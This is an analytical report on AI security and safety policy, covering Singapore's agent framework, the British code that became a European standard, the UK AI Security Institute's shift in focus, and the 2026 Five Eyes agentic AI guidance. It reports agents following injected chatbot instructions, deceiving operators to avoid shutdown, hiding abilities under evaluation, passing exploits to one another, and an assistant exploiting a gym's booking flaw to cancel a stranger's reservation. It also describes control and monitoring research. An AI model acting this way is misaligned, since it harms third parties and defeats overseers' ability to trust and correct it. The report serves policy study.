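This kind of limit can work whether or not there is an attacker. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources sets which records the agent may use and how much it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against those limits and blocks anything outside them, "whether from erroneous reasoning or adversarial prompts". An expense claim the agent wrongly approves could still get through if it falls within the limits.

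Google, CSA, IMDA and Singapore's government technology agency also tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one test, the agent helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases it included personal details that the application didn't need. According to its logged reasoning, it sometimes assumed it had to include everything it had been given. In another test, the agent had to talk to outside chatbots, and it sometimes followed malicious instructions from one of them to visit arbitrary web addresses. A list of permitted websites would help against the malicious chatbot. For the oversharing, which such a list wouldn't address, the testers suggested more specific instructions.

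Organisations can also apply the shared advice unevenly. Stability Solutions, which builds data verification systems, runs 26 agents internally and gives them access to as much company information as possible. When it built an agent for outsiders, it gave that agent a separate, selected set of data and had employees check incoming questions, because untrusted third parties could compromise it. IMDA includes this as an example of good practice, yet the internal agents have far more access and can take actions. If one of them went wrong without being attacked, it could do more damage than the external agent. The company has followed a threat model and, at least for its internal agents, departed from IMDA's own advice on least privilege.

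### How British advice became a European standard

Voluntary advice can quickly gain force without a vote in any legislature, as British guidance on AI security shows. The NCSC and CISA published guidelines in November 2023. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) turned them into a draft code and asked for comments from May to August 2024. In *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, DSIT already planned to take the code to a global standards body.

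DSIT published the final version, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, in January 2025 with 13 principles. DSIT reports that 80% of respondents endorsed its plan and that support for each principle ranged from 83% to 90%, though respondents were self-selected. The code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, as standards bodies do, but the requirements bind only organisations that want to claim they follow the code.

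DSIT and the NCSC then submitted the code to ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. ETSI had a technical specification by April 2025, and in December it adopted a full European Standard, EN 304 223, published as *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The standard has the same 13 principles as the British code. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, by the trade association techUK, traces the standard to the code and the 2023 guidelines.

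The change from specification to European Standard matters because national standards bodies have to review and approve a European Standard, as CADE, a digital governance project, explains. They must then adopt it, and ETSI gave them until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse this one nationally and withdraw any conflicting national standard. In under three years, advice from cyber agencies had become the agreed European text on AI security. Companies can still ignore it, but they will struggle to find a competing national standard to follow.

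The European Commission requested the standards that support the AI Act from two other standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023, while the Act was still a draft. These standards are meant to supply the technical detail for the Act's binding requirements for high-risk systems, including the one on cybersecurity. A company that follows one of them is legally presumed to comply only after the Commission has listed that standard in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, so a company that meets a listed cybersecurity standard could still break the Act's rules on human oversight.

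EN 304 223 gives no such presumption by itself. ETSI cites the AI Act only among references that may be useful but are not needed for conformance. Estonia adopted the standard at the end of 2025, and its catalogue entry for the ETSI text lists "None" under directives and regulations. A company could still show a regulator that it followed the standard as evidence of good security, but the regulator would not have to accept it.

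For general-purpose models, the AI Act also relies on a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Providers that sign can use the code to show that they meet the Act's duties. Those that refuse must still meet the duties and show compliance in another way. Refusing to follow the British code brings no comparable burden.

### Contracts, audits and courts

Contracts are often the quickest way to make advice binding. DSIT tells organisations that use an outside provider to carry out due diligence and says they should ensure that the provider follows the code. IMDA recommends contract terms on security, performance and data protection. If a supplier breaks terms it has signed, the buyer can sue or cancel. But if the supplier's agent treats a job applicant unfairly, the applicant usually can't do either, because they are not a party to the contract.

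NIST's catalogue of security controls for contractors that hold sensitive government information (Special Publication 800-171) is not binding by itself, but US Defense Department contracts require many suppliers to follow it. Since November 2025 the department has been phasing in a rule that suppliers must show compliance to win contracts, in some cases to an outside assessor. Suppliers that misrepresent their security can face a fraud case. In 2024, Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements in defence and NASA contracts. Government buyers could also require suppliers to follow guidance on AI agents.

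ETSI has a companion specification, TS 104 216, for evaluating AI systems against EN 304 223, but some provisions are easier to audit than others. An assessor can easily see whether a company has published a policy on reporting vulnerabilities, as the British code requires. The code also requires systems to withstand "unexpected inputs", which is much harder to verify because the assessor can try only some of them. Companies that want a certificate may therefore put most of their effort into the requirements that are easy to document.

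In court, published guidance can be evidence of what a careful company would have done, though following it doesn't guarantee a successful defence. Some American states also give a specific legal defence to some companies that follow it. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against certain data breach lawsuits if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's on cybersecurity. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a defence to a company that finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's risk framework for generative AI. Neither state requires companies to follow NIST's frameworks.

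### Who bears the duty

In some, but not all, of the main documents, security guidance puts the burden on the organisation using AI, while safety rules put it on the maker. CSA addresses system owners, and the Five Eyes guidance of May 2026 is about adopting agents. The AI Act places most of its duties for high-risk systems on providers, the companies that develop them or put their name on them.

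The British code is a clear exception. DSIT divides responsibility among developers, "system operators" who deploy the AI, and "data custodians" who control the data. Nine of the 13 principles cover design and development. Developers are among those primarily responsible for all nine, and system operators for eight. The principle on documenting data, models and prompts applies mainly to developers. The October 2026 security guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is also for organisations that train models.

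IMDA's framework is an exception in the other direction. It covers bias, unfairness and the loss of workers' skills, which are typical subjects of safety guidance, but it places accountability mainly on the organisation that deploys the agent. IMDA also expects users to take some responsibility, for instance by checking the information an agent gives them. Even the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs and assign people to oversee those systems. A deployer that substantially changes such a system can also take on the provider's duties.

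Who bears the duty seems to depend more on which stage a document covers and whom its publisher can influence than on whether the publisher works in security or safety. Advice on adopting AI naturally addresses adopters. IMDA can reach Singaporean businesses that deploy agents more easily than it can reach the American and Chinese developers of the underlying models. The EU can regulate foreign developers because they want to sell in its market.

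The British code also leaves out some people affected by AI systems they don't use. DSIT defines "affected entities" as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. Read literally, this excludes a job applicant rejected on the basis of a recruiter's AI system, because the decision affects the applicant directly. An applicant who never used the system is not an end-user either. The wording may be a drafting mistake, but it matters because one of the code's principles concerns communication with end-users and affected entities.

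An organisation may also have a duty without the means to carry it out. DSIT requires developers who can't resolve a security threat to tell system operators about it, so that the operators can include it in their own threat models. The operators must then tell the end-users. Each step passes the problem to someone with less control over the model. IMDA acknowledges that agents from outside suppliers are hard to observe and control. It advises buyers to ask for logs and security features and, if the supplier won't provide them, to find another product or give the agent less to do.

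The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, has taken this advice. By default, it keeps agents that come with a supplier's software inside that supplier's products, away from the rest of MSD's systems. This can contain an agent that misbehaves. If the agent has learned to cheat on its tasks, for example by deleting tests that a program fails, MSD can block the deletion or stop using the agent, but only the developer can change the training that produced the behaviour.

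## The UK institute's change from safety to security

The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (AISI under either name). If a security label displaces work on misalignment, a comparison of AISI's publications from before and after the renaming should show it. The comparison is rough because AI systems also became far more capable over the same period, which would have altered the institute's priorities whatever its name.

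AISI often tests advanced models before companies release them. In its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers listed four subjects for its early evaluations:

- Dual-use capabilities, such as help with cyber crime or weapons
- Societal impacts, including biased outputs, discrimination, manipulation and effects on democracy
- System safety and security, including how well a model's safeguards hold up against people who try to break them
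- Loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene

"Both AI safety and security are in scope," the paper says. Misalignment falls mainly under loss of control.

### What the minister told Parliament

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. In the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said that AISI's work "won't change" but that a "renewed focus" would protect citizens from people who want to use AI against the country's institutions. AISI also gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

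Ten days later Kyle explained the change in a written statement to Parliament (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). He said AISI concentrates on serious risks "with security implications", and gave chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. Its work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias". His department, DSIT, handled those issues elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems are trustworthy. Kyle said the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on".

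Kyle (2025) was firmer in a letter he sent the same day to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that AISI "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". The letter limits the institute's future work, whereas the statement to Parliament describes what it had been doing.

Both texts also warn of a risk other than the listed crimes. Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility of risks "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. Misalignment therefore stayed within the institute's remit, although he named no team or budget for it.

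### The objections

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from AISI's scope, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He doubted that anyone else had a plan to deal with it. He also pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that neglecting the problem could turn the public against AI. In the best-known Dutch case, which did not involve hacking, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of risk-scoring software.

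Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He feared the largest internet platforms would decide what data AI models learn from.

The objection closest to concerns about misalignment came from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group. Its *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) argued that AISI would now cover only harms with "a clear perpetrator". That would leave out an AI system that malfunctions while running a power grid or trading in financial markets. The Center compared this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane and ignoring whether it is safe. It accepted that people could reasonably debate the merits of work on bias, but regarded malfunction as an objective harm that nobody should leave out.

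Khlaaf (2025), writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, welcomed signs that AISI might examine the military use of AI, because advanced models have security weaknesses and can leak sensitive training data. But she feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear AI systems for military use before they were ready. She wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. The press release about AISI's new name also announced a government agreement with Anthropic, whose models AISI tests.

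AISI had already partly answered this point. Ilott and Leung published *Our First Year* in November 2024, when they were AISI's director and chief technology officer. *Our First Year* says that AISI's tests are not "government safety certificates" and that AISI never endorses a model as safe. But it also says that AISI can't publish all its results, because some are sensitive. So outsiders can't fully judge how thorough the tests are.

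### What AISI worked on before and after

AISI's own lists of subjects changed less than its name.

| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | First-year review, November 2024 | Research agenda, May 2025 | Research areas, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control or misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, across three areas |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
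| Wider effects on society | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Research on misalignment grew after the renaming, contrary to the Center for AI Policy's fear. AISI's first grant fund under the new name offered researchers up to £200,000 each for work on subjects including oversight and control of highly capable systems, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. Around the same time, AISI explained that nobody can yet guarantee that such systems will do what people intend, and that safeguards against misuse are not built to withstand a misaligned AI.

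Control research looks for ways to stop a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. One group of researchers designs protections, such as a second AI that monitors the first. Another group plays the part of a misaligned model and tries to get past them. Some of the protections come from cyber security, and researchers in effect treat the AI as the attacker.

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, has a section on autonomous systems. The team studies whether models can get around the measures meant to control them, and how prone they are to take "severely misaligned actions". It maps the risks using STPA and fault tree analysis, both safety engineering techniques. The institute was therefore doing hazard analysis on misalignment under its new name a year before the Five Eyes agencies recommended STPA for AI agents.

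The same team built 50 tasks to measure whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. In one task, the model does a legitimate job and tries to smuggle out a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, without a second AI noticing. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* reported that the institute's research agenda put increasing emphasis on alignment and control.

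In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund, with partners that included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Not all of the money was public, but the fund was a much bigger commitment to research on misalignment than anything Kyle had mentioned in February.

By the end of 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 models and expanded its alignment tests, its then director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). It was also trying to detect sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during a test. Ilott and Leung had counted 16 models in the first year, so the number tested per year stayed roughly level while the tests became more varied. By June 2026, the AI Security Institute listed alignment, control and autonomy as separate research areas.

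The number of areas doesn't show how many people work in each. Early in 2024, the AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. In its 2025 agenda, AISI called itself the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, October 2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI, more than the £100 million that its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, started with in 2023. The Treasury did not divide the new money by subject.

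Work on misalignment therefore grew in absolute terms, but its share of the total may not have. Cyber research grew too, and it produced some of AISI's most quoted results. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reported that AISI at first found the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 found it doubling in under five. The first rate means growth of about 2.8 times a year, and the second means more than five times.

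Loss of control was nonetheless the subject on which AISI had the most political influence in late 2026. At the end of November its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham then warned a parliamentary committee about AI that could improve itself without human direction. His first proposed international principle was that AI "does what we want" and that people can notice when it fails and intervene (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). This principle is close to a definition of alignment and does not involve an attacker.

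### Societal effects, and who looks after bias

The institute continued to study societal effects, but more narrowly. Before the renaming, it had hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead research on societal impacts. Afterwards it split the subject into "human influence" and "societal resilience". In 2025 it published a study of AI persuasion in *Science*, with more than 76,000 participants. In April 2026 it published research on reducing sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. A partnership with Microsoft in May 2026 included work on societal resilience.

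These projects don't fit the claim that AISI covers only harms with a perpetrator. A chatbot that flatters a lonely user into a bad decision may have no malicious person behind it. However, the research agenda does lean towards misuse, because it defines human influence as the risk of AI "being used to" manipulate or deceive people.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's objection has held up better. According to The Independent, when Rishi Sunak set up AISI as prime minister in 2023, he promised that it would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. AISI has not listed bias among its subjects since it was renamed, and Kyle assigned the issue to weak substitutes. One was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition the government opened in October 2023 with up to £400,000, one three-hundredth of the extra money AISI received in 2026.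 It funded projects to reduce bias in particular uses of AI, such as recruitment, and had no continuing duty to check new models for bias.

AI assurance continued partly as industrial policy. In a later UK government press release, *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*, ministers described plans to "corner a new AI trust industry". An assurance company can check a client's system for bias, but only when the client requests the check and pays for it.

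Then, in July 2026, Burnham broke up DSIT, the department that Kyle had told his critics "addresses these issues in other places". According to the UK government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI and AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office. The culture department took over online safety and misinformation, and the Office for Equality and Opportunity moved from the Cabinet Office to the local government ministry. The fact sheet does not mention AI bias, the Fairness Innovation Challenge or assurance.

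Two regulators address some of the same problems under older laws. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can enforce the Equality Act against an employer whose AI system discriminates. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, published a strategy in June 2025 that prioritised police facial recognition and automated decisions in recruitment. If an AI system unfairly rejects a job applicant in Britain, the applicant can therefore turn to a regulator. But these regulators mostly deal with organisations that use AI, and neither has AISI's arrangements for testing advanced models before release. If a new model gives systematically worse advice to one group of people, a regulator would probably learn of it only after the model was in use.

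The Treasury's October package also listed funding for research on jobs separately from AISI's money, with £10 million a year to study how AI will reshape work.

### Why the work changed

The renaming could have changed the institute's remit, changed only how its work was presented, or announced a change that had already happened. The evidence supports a different explanation for each part of AISI's work.

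Most of the change on bias came before Kyle spoke. Ilott and Leung did not mention bias when they described AISI's tests three months earlier, in November 2024. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said in the press release that its focus had been on security "from the start", which is a fair description of 2024 but hard to reconcile with the founding paper or with Sunak's promise. Kyle's letter still made a difference. AISI had only stopped listing bias, but now a minister had publicly ruled it out, so a future director would find it harder to bring back.

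The work on crime was a real change, with a new criminal misuse team in February 2025 and criminal misuse among the six risk areas in the research agenda three months later. AISI already had ties with the security services, having worked with national security experts from its first year, but these ties became more prominent. Beaumont had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute*. He wrote that AISI had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit", which is hard to reconcile with Kyle's assurance that the priorities had always been the same.

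Much of the rest of the change was in presentation. Kyle announced the new name in the same week that Britain and the United States declined to sign an international AI agreement in Paris. In his *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and talked about economic growth. The mission statement changed mainly in wording. In 2024 AISI's mission was to give governments an empirical understanding of "the safety of advanced AI systems", and by 2026 the AI Security Institute's mission was to give them a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI". Burnham has since returned to the term "AI safety" but hasn't changed the institute's name.

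The growth in misalignment research probably had little to do with the institute's new name. Models became better at acting alone, and in the summer of 2026 several of them did things their operators had not intended. In August, the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one of its own cyber tests. The institute would have had the same reasons to expand this research under its old name, so the British case shows at most that the word "security" did not prevent the expansion.

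The security framing is easier to see in the remedies ministers chose. In September, AI minister Narayan told Parliament that the summer's incidents showed how advances in AI can create "new security challenges" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). He said that the NCSC's existing advice, together with comprehensive monitoring, would "almost certainly" have prevented them. The government would consider whether to strengthen its cyber security framework for autonomous AI, and AISI would supply evidence and expertise. Narayan described alignment as part of AISI's job, but most of the measures he announced were about containing agents or recovering from attacks, and few were about why an agent would try to get out.

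## Misalignment in the cyber agencies' 2026 guidance on AI agents

On 1 May 2026, six cyber agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the first Five Eyes guidance on securing AI agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate, wrote it with the US agencies CISA and NSA and the Canadian, New Zealand and British cyber security centres. Mayer Brown's legal briefing *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) counts more than 100 recommendations in it. The guidance describes several kinds of misalignment, including deception, so it is useful for checking how much of the problem a threat model can cover.

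### The same agencies in 2024

Two years earlier, all six agencies and the FBI had jointly written *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (NSA, 2024) for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else. Its intended readers were defence companies and the owners of national security systems. The agencies wanted to improve the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, make sure organisations dealt with known vulnerabilities, and help them respond to malicious activity.

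In 2024 the agencies saw an AI system mainly as something an outsider might steal or hijack. They singled out the model's weights as critical and recommended storing them in an isolated vault that nobody could open alone. They also told operators to watch for drift in the data as a possible sign of compromise, but did not mention innocent causes, such as a company gaining a new kind of customer.

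Some of this advice would have helped even without an attacker. Operators were supposed to test each new version for accuracy and be able to return to the old one if an update "introduces problems". But specification gaming and deception were not among the risks it listed, partly because the advice was about machine learning in general, and most such systems in 2024 produced a prediction or text for a person to act on.

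### Five categories of risk

By 2026 the agencies were writing about AI systems that act on their own, and they widened the scope of their guidance to include "risks arising from agentic AI behaviour". They sorted the risks into five categories and illustrated each with a scenario.

| Category | What it covers | The scenario | Is there an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Agents with more access than they need; stolen or faked identities | A purchasing agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. Someone compromises a minor tool it uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. | Yes |
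| Design and configuration | Insecure set-up, such as checking permissions only at start-up | A customer support agent relies on a poorly reviewed scheduling component. Someone compromises the component and reaches billing and refunds. | Yes |
| Behaviour | Agents that act unexpectedly, cause harm or become exploitable | An insider asks an update agent to install a patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs. | Yes |
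| Structural | Failures that spread among connected agents and tools | Agents keep handing each other vague tasks until the system strains, then accept each other's hallucinations. One of them picks a malicious or misconfigured tool. | Possibly, at a late stage |
| Accountability | Decisions that nobody can trace | Several agents together approve a payment or update a record wrongly, and nobody can tell which one caused the error. | No |

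Three of the five scenarios depend on a malicious person. The structural scenario starts with a design flaw and would do damage even if nobody had tampered with the tool. Only the accountability scenario has no attacker, and it is about the difficulty of explaining a mistake afterwards.

The behaviour scenario is an odd choice. The update agent does exactly what the insider asks, and it has permission to do so, but the insider should not be giving the order. A company could fix this by checking who sent each request, but that check would not stop an agent from deleting the logs on its own initiative to hide a failed update.

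The five illustrations are a small sample, and the text around them gives a different impression. The agencies list four kinds of behaviour risk. Three of them (goal misalignment, deception and emergent capabilities) can arise without an attacker, but the agencies chose to illustrate the fourth, malicious exploitation.

Readers seem to have noticed the attacks in the guidance more readily than the other risks. Mayer Brown's summary of behaviour risks for clients mentioned agents acting in unexpected ways and listed prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoned data and deceptive inputs, but left out specification gaming and deception by the agent itself. The notice from CISA (2026) was slightly better, giving "emergent behaviors" as one of three examples of new cybersecurity risks.

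### What the agencies write about misalignment

The agencies define specification gaming much as AI researchers do. In their example, a company tells an agent to maximise a system's uptime, and the agent disables security updates because they require a restart. They also describe two related problems, agents taking extreme actions because they pursue a goal too hard and agents misinterpreting ambiguous requests.

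The agencies also write that some AI systems have shown a capacity for "strategic deception", which means giving false information or hiding what they can do and what they intend. An agent might misreport its actions to avoid being shut down, or find a vulnerability and conceal it.

Agents may also behave differently when they are under evaluation. The agencies attribute this to designers optimising agents for performance on key tests, which can lead the agents to adapt to particular situations. They put "awareness" in quotation marks and take no position on what the agent experiences, but the practical difficulty is the same either way. Suppose a company tests a payments agent on 200 fake invoices, and it refers every suspicious one to a person. If the agent is responding to something that distinguishes the fakes from real invoices, the company has learned very little about how it will treat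 real ones.

This is much more than the same agencies offered in 2024, and a safety regulator could have written most of it. The security perspective is clearer in the consequences the agencies describe. The uptime agent leaves a server without updates, and the deceptive agent hides a vulnerability. In both examples, misalignment matters because it helps a future attacker. The triage agent described earlier, which learned to put borderline patients in the routine queue, would not help an attacker in this way. The agencies' definition of specification gaming covers it, but a reader who learned from their examples might not think of it.

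The agencies use "rogue agents" even more narrowly. In ordinary speech, a rogue agent acts against its operator's wishes. The agencies use the phrase as a heading in the structural category for agents that someone has compromised, for instance by stealing their credentials or tampering with their supply chain. By October, the trade press was again using "rogue" in its ordinary sense. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026), for example, covers the American guidance for incidents that no attacker directs.

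The agencies mention bias three times, each in passing. They write that poisoned data can bias an agent's decisions, that interactions among several agents can amplify bias, and that operators should monitor for signs of it. They do not explain what those signs would be or who might suffer, so the guidance would not help an operator discover that an agent gives worse service to people writing in a second language.

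### Which recommendations help when there is no attacker

Many of the recommendations limit what an agent can do, and those limits often work whatever the reason for its behaviour. Others check that nobody has impersonated or altered the agent, which doesn't help if the real, unaltered agent is misaligned.

| Recommendation | Risk it mainly addresses | Would it help with no attacker? |
|---|---|---|
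| Give the agent only the access its task requires | Privilege | Yes, except for harm it can do within the task |
| Authenticate every message between agents | Privilege | No, because a misaligned agent has a valid identity |
| Filter inputs for prompt injection | Behaviour | No |
| Test specifically for specification gaming | Behaviour | Yes, but mainly a job for developers |
| Require human approval for high-impact actions | Behaviour | Yes, if the approver can see what the action will do |
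| Check for goal drift | Behaviour | Sometimes |
| Prepare to reverse actions and restore earlier versions | Behaviour, structural | Yes, for actions that someone can undo |
| Isolate agents from each other | Structural | Yes |
| Compare agents' reports with system logs | Accountability | Yes |
| Analyse the whole system with STPA | All five | Yes |

The uptime agent shows why some of these measures are weaker than they look. The agencies recommend monitoring for goal drift by comparing an agent's active objective with the approved one before it acts. The uptime agent would pass this check because it is still pursuing its approved objective, which was to maximise uptime. The check would help if an agent had replaced its goal during a long task, or if an outsider had replaced it, but it can't detect that the company approved a bad goal.

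Anomaly detection has a similar weakness. The agencies suggest learning an agent's normal behaviour and raising an alert when it does something unusual. If the uptime agent has blocked updates since its first week, blocking them would count as normal and raise no alert. Fixed rules, which the agencies also suggest, would work better here if someone had thought to write one about updates.

The guidance also recommends that agents give cryptographic proof that they are running the expected code. This would expose an agent that an intruder had modified, but the uptime agent would pass because it is running the code the company approved.

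Requiring human approval could stop an agent from switching off updates, but only if the company had included changes to update settings among the actions that need approval. The agencies sensibly say that designers or operators, never the agent, must decide which actions those are. If nobody stopped the change, an administrator could switch updates back on in a minute, but undoing a break-in that happened while they were off would be much harder.

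One recommendation explicitly covers specification gaming. Developers should look for it with adversarial testing and reward modelling, which is building a model to score an agent's behaviour during training, and should include "security constraints alongside performance goals". For the uptime agent, that might mean a penalty for every missed update. The triage agent would need a penalty for every urgent patient left waiting, but few people would call that a security constraint.

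The most useful advice on deception is to avoid relying on what the agent reports. The agencies want several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs that the agents can't write to. If an agent reports that it installed a patch and the log shows that it didn't, the operator can identify the false report without knowing why the agent made it.

The agencies also recommend having agents check each other and letting a group of agents approve moderately important actions. This is a reasonable defence if an attacker has compromised one agent, but it is less reliable if the agents are copies of one model, because they are likely to share its faults. Agents can also cooperate in ways their operators never intended. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), OpenAI's agents discovered during testing that they could leave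 messages for later agents, and used this to exchange exploits and credentials.

To guard against agents that hide their abilities or behave differently when tested, the agencies say developers should vary the conditions and timing of their evaluations and use techniques that draw out everything an agent can do, such as sampling many responses to the same request. If an agent shows a dangerous skill in 2% of attempts, a single attempt will probably miss it, while 50 independent attempts have a 64% chance of revealing it at least once. But this assumes that the agent fails at random, and if it recognises the test and holds back every time, 50 attempts may reveal no more than one.

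The agencies admit that current tests are poor. Small changes in wording can alter the results, and the tests only partly reflect real conditions, so the agencies consider reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". They conclude by telling organisations to "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. That assumption applies even when there is no attacker, and an organisation that acted on it would have some protection against kinds of misalignment that nobody has yet described.

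### Only low-risk tasks

The most restrictive advice, given in the introduction, is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". If organisations followed it, the reason for an agent's misbehaviour would matter much less, because an agent that can do little damage is fairly safe whether hacked, confused or deceptive. The advice also makes sense for agencies that don't trust the available tests.

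But in much of the document, the agencies assume that organisations will ignore the advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks. They note that agents already work in critical infrastructure and defence. They recommend that both a person and a group of agents approve high-stakes actions, and that agents receive temporary credentials for high-impact ones. An organisation that followed the advice would have few such actions to approve.

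The conclusion also omits the word "only", advising organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and deploy agents incrementally. Mayer Brown emphasised this version to its clients. In a notice of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) likewise encouraged organisations to start with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". A company could therefore cite the same agencies to support either a strict limit or gradual expansion, and most will prefer expansion.

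The agencies never define a low-risk task, but they advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Classifying actions is safer than classifying tasks because a harmless task can lead an agent to a harmful action. The agencies recognise this and ask for controls that stop agents on low-risk work from moving into "higher-risk activities" by themselves.

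### AI security as ordinary cybersecurity

The agencies want organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. They reason that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems", which run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many of the same threats as other IT systems. In 2024 they similarly recommended putting one person in charge of security for both the AI system and the rest of the organisation.

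This makes practical sense because many organisations already have staff who watch logs, revoke passwords and cut off a machine's network access at any hour. If an agent starts copying customer records to an outside server, these people can stop it before anyone knows whether a thief or the agent itself was responsible. A new AI team would need time to acquire the same tools and authority.

The weakness is that misalignment often begins with decisions that security teams don't make. An operations manager probably chose uptime as the agent's goal. A security team would normally check which systems the agent could reach and who could give it instructions, but might never ask whether uptime was the right goal. The agencies warn that controls designed for people do not always work for agents.

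The agencies' advice on incidents shows the limits of the existing frameworks. They say organisations should write and test procedures to "detect, contain and recover from agent compromise". Nobody has compromised the uptime agent, so a security team that followed this literally might not open an incident. The advice to restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly would still apply, but the agencies give no specific advice on how to investigate an agent that has deceived its operator or when to stop using it. They do recommend CAST, a companion to STPA for finding the causes of an accident, and want organisations to use it for safety concerns as well as security ones.

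### The gym booking

In August 2026 ASD used the May guidance to explain a real case. An Australian man, whom ABC News called Andrew, had asked his AI assistant to book his gym classes. The assistant was OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that Singapore's agencies had already warned about, and it reportedly used Anthropic's Claude as its underlying model.

The agent got around the gym's limit on advance bookings and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked about moving up the waiting list for a class. The booking software did not check whether a customer was allowed to cancel someone else's reservation, and the agent used this flaw to remove the person at the top of the list. It told Andrew that it had "tested this" and that he had moved from fourth to third, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*. When he asked it to put the other customer back, it said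 it couldn't.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded the day after ABC's report. It said the incident highlighted the risks of "goal misalignment and unintended behaviour" described in the May guidance, and it explained specification gaming in the same terms. There was no attacker, and the cyber agency publicly attributed the intrusion to misalignment.

The label mostly fits, because Andrew got the better place in the queue that he wanted, but by a method he had not approved. Axios reported that he told the agent to move him up, while Information Age reported that he asked whether it could. If he only asked a question, the agent did more than game its instructions, because an answer would have been enough. Some people also doubted the story because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, said the latest models from leading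 developers will usually refuse to do such things.

The agency advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Nearly everyone would count booking a gym class as one, so Andrew could have followed the advice and still ended up with an agent that exploited a security flaw and harmed a stranger.

Least privilege would not have helped Andrew much either. The agent needed access to his gym account to make bookings, and that access was apparently enough to cancel someone else's booking. The gym's software in effect let any customer cancel any reservation, and Andrew had no way of knowing that.

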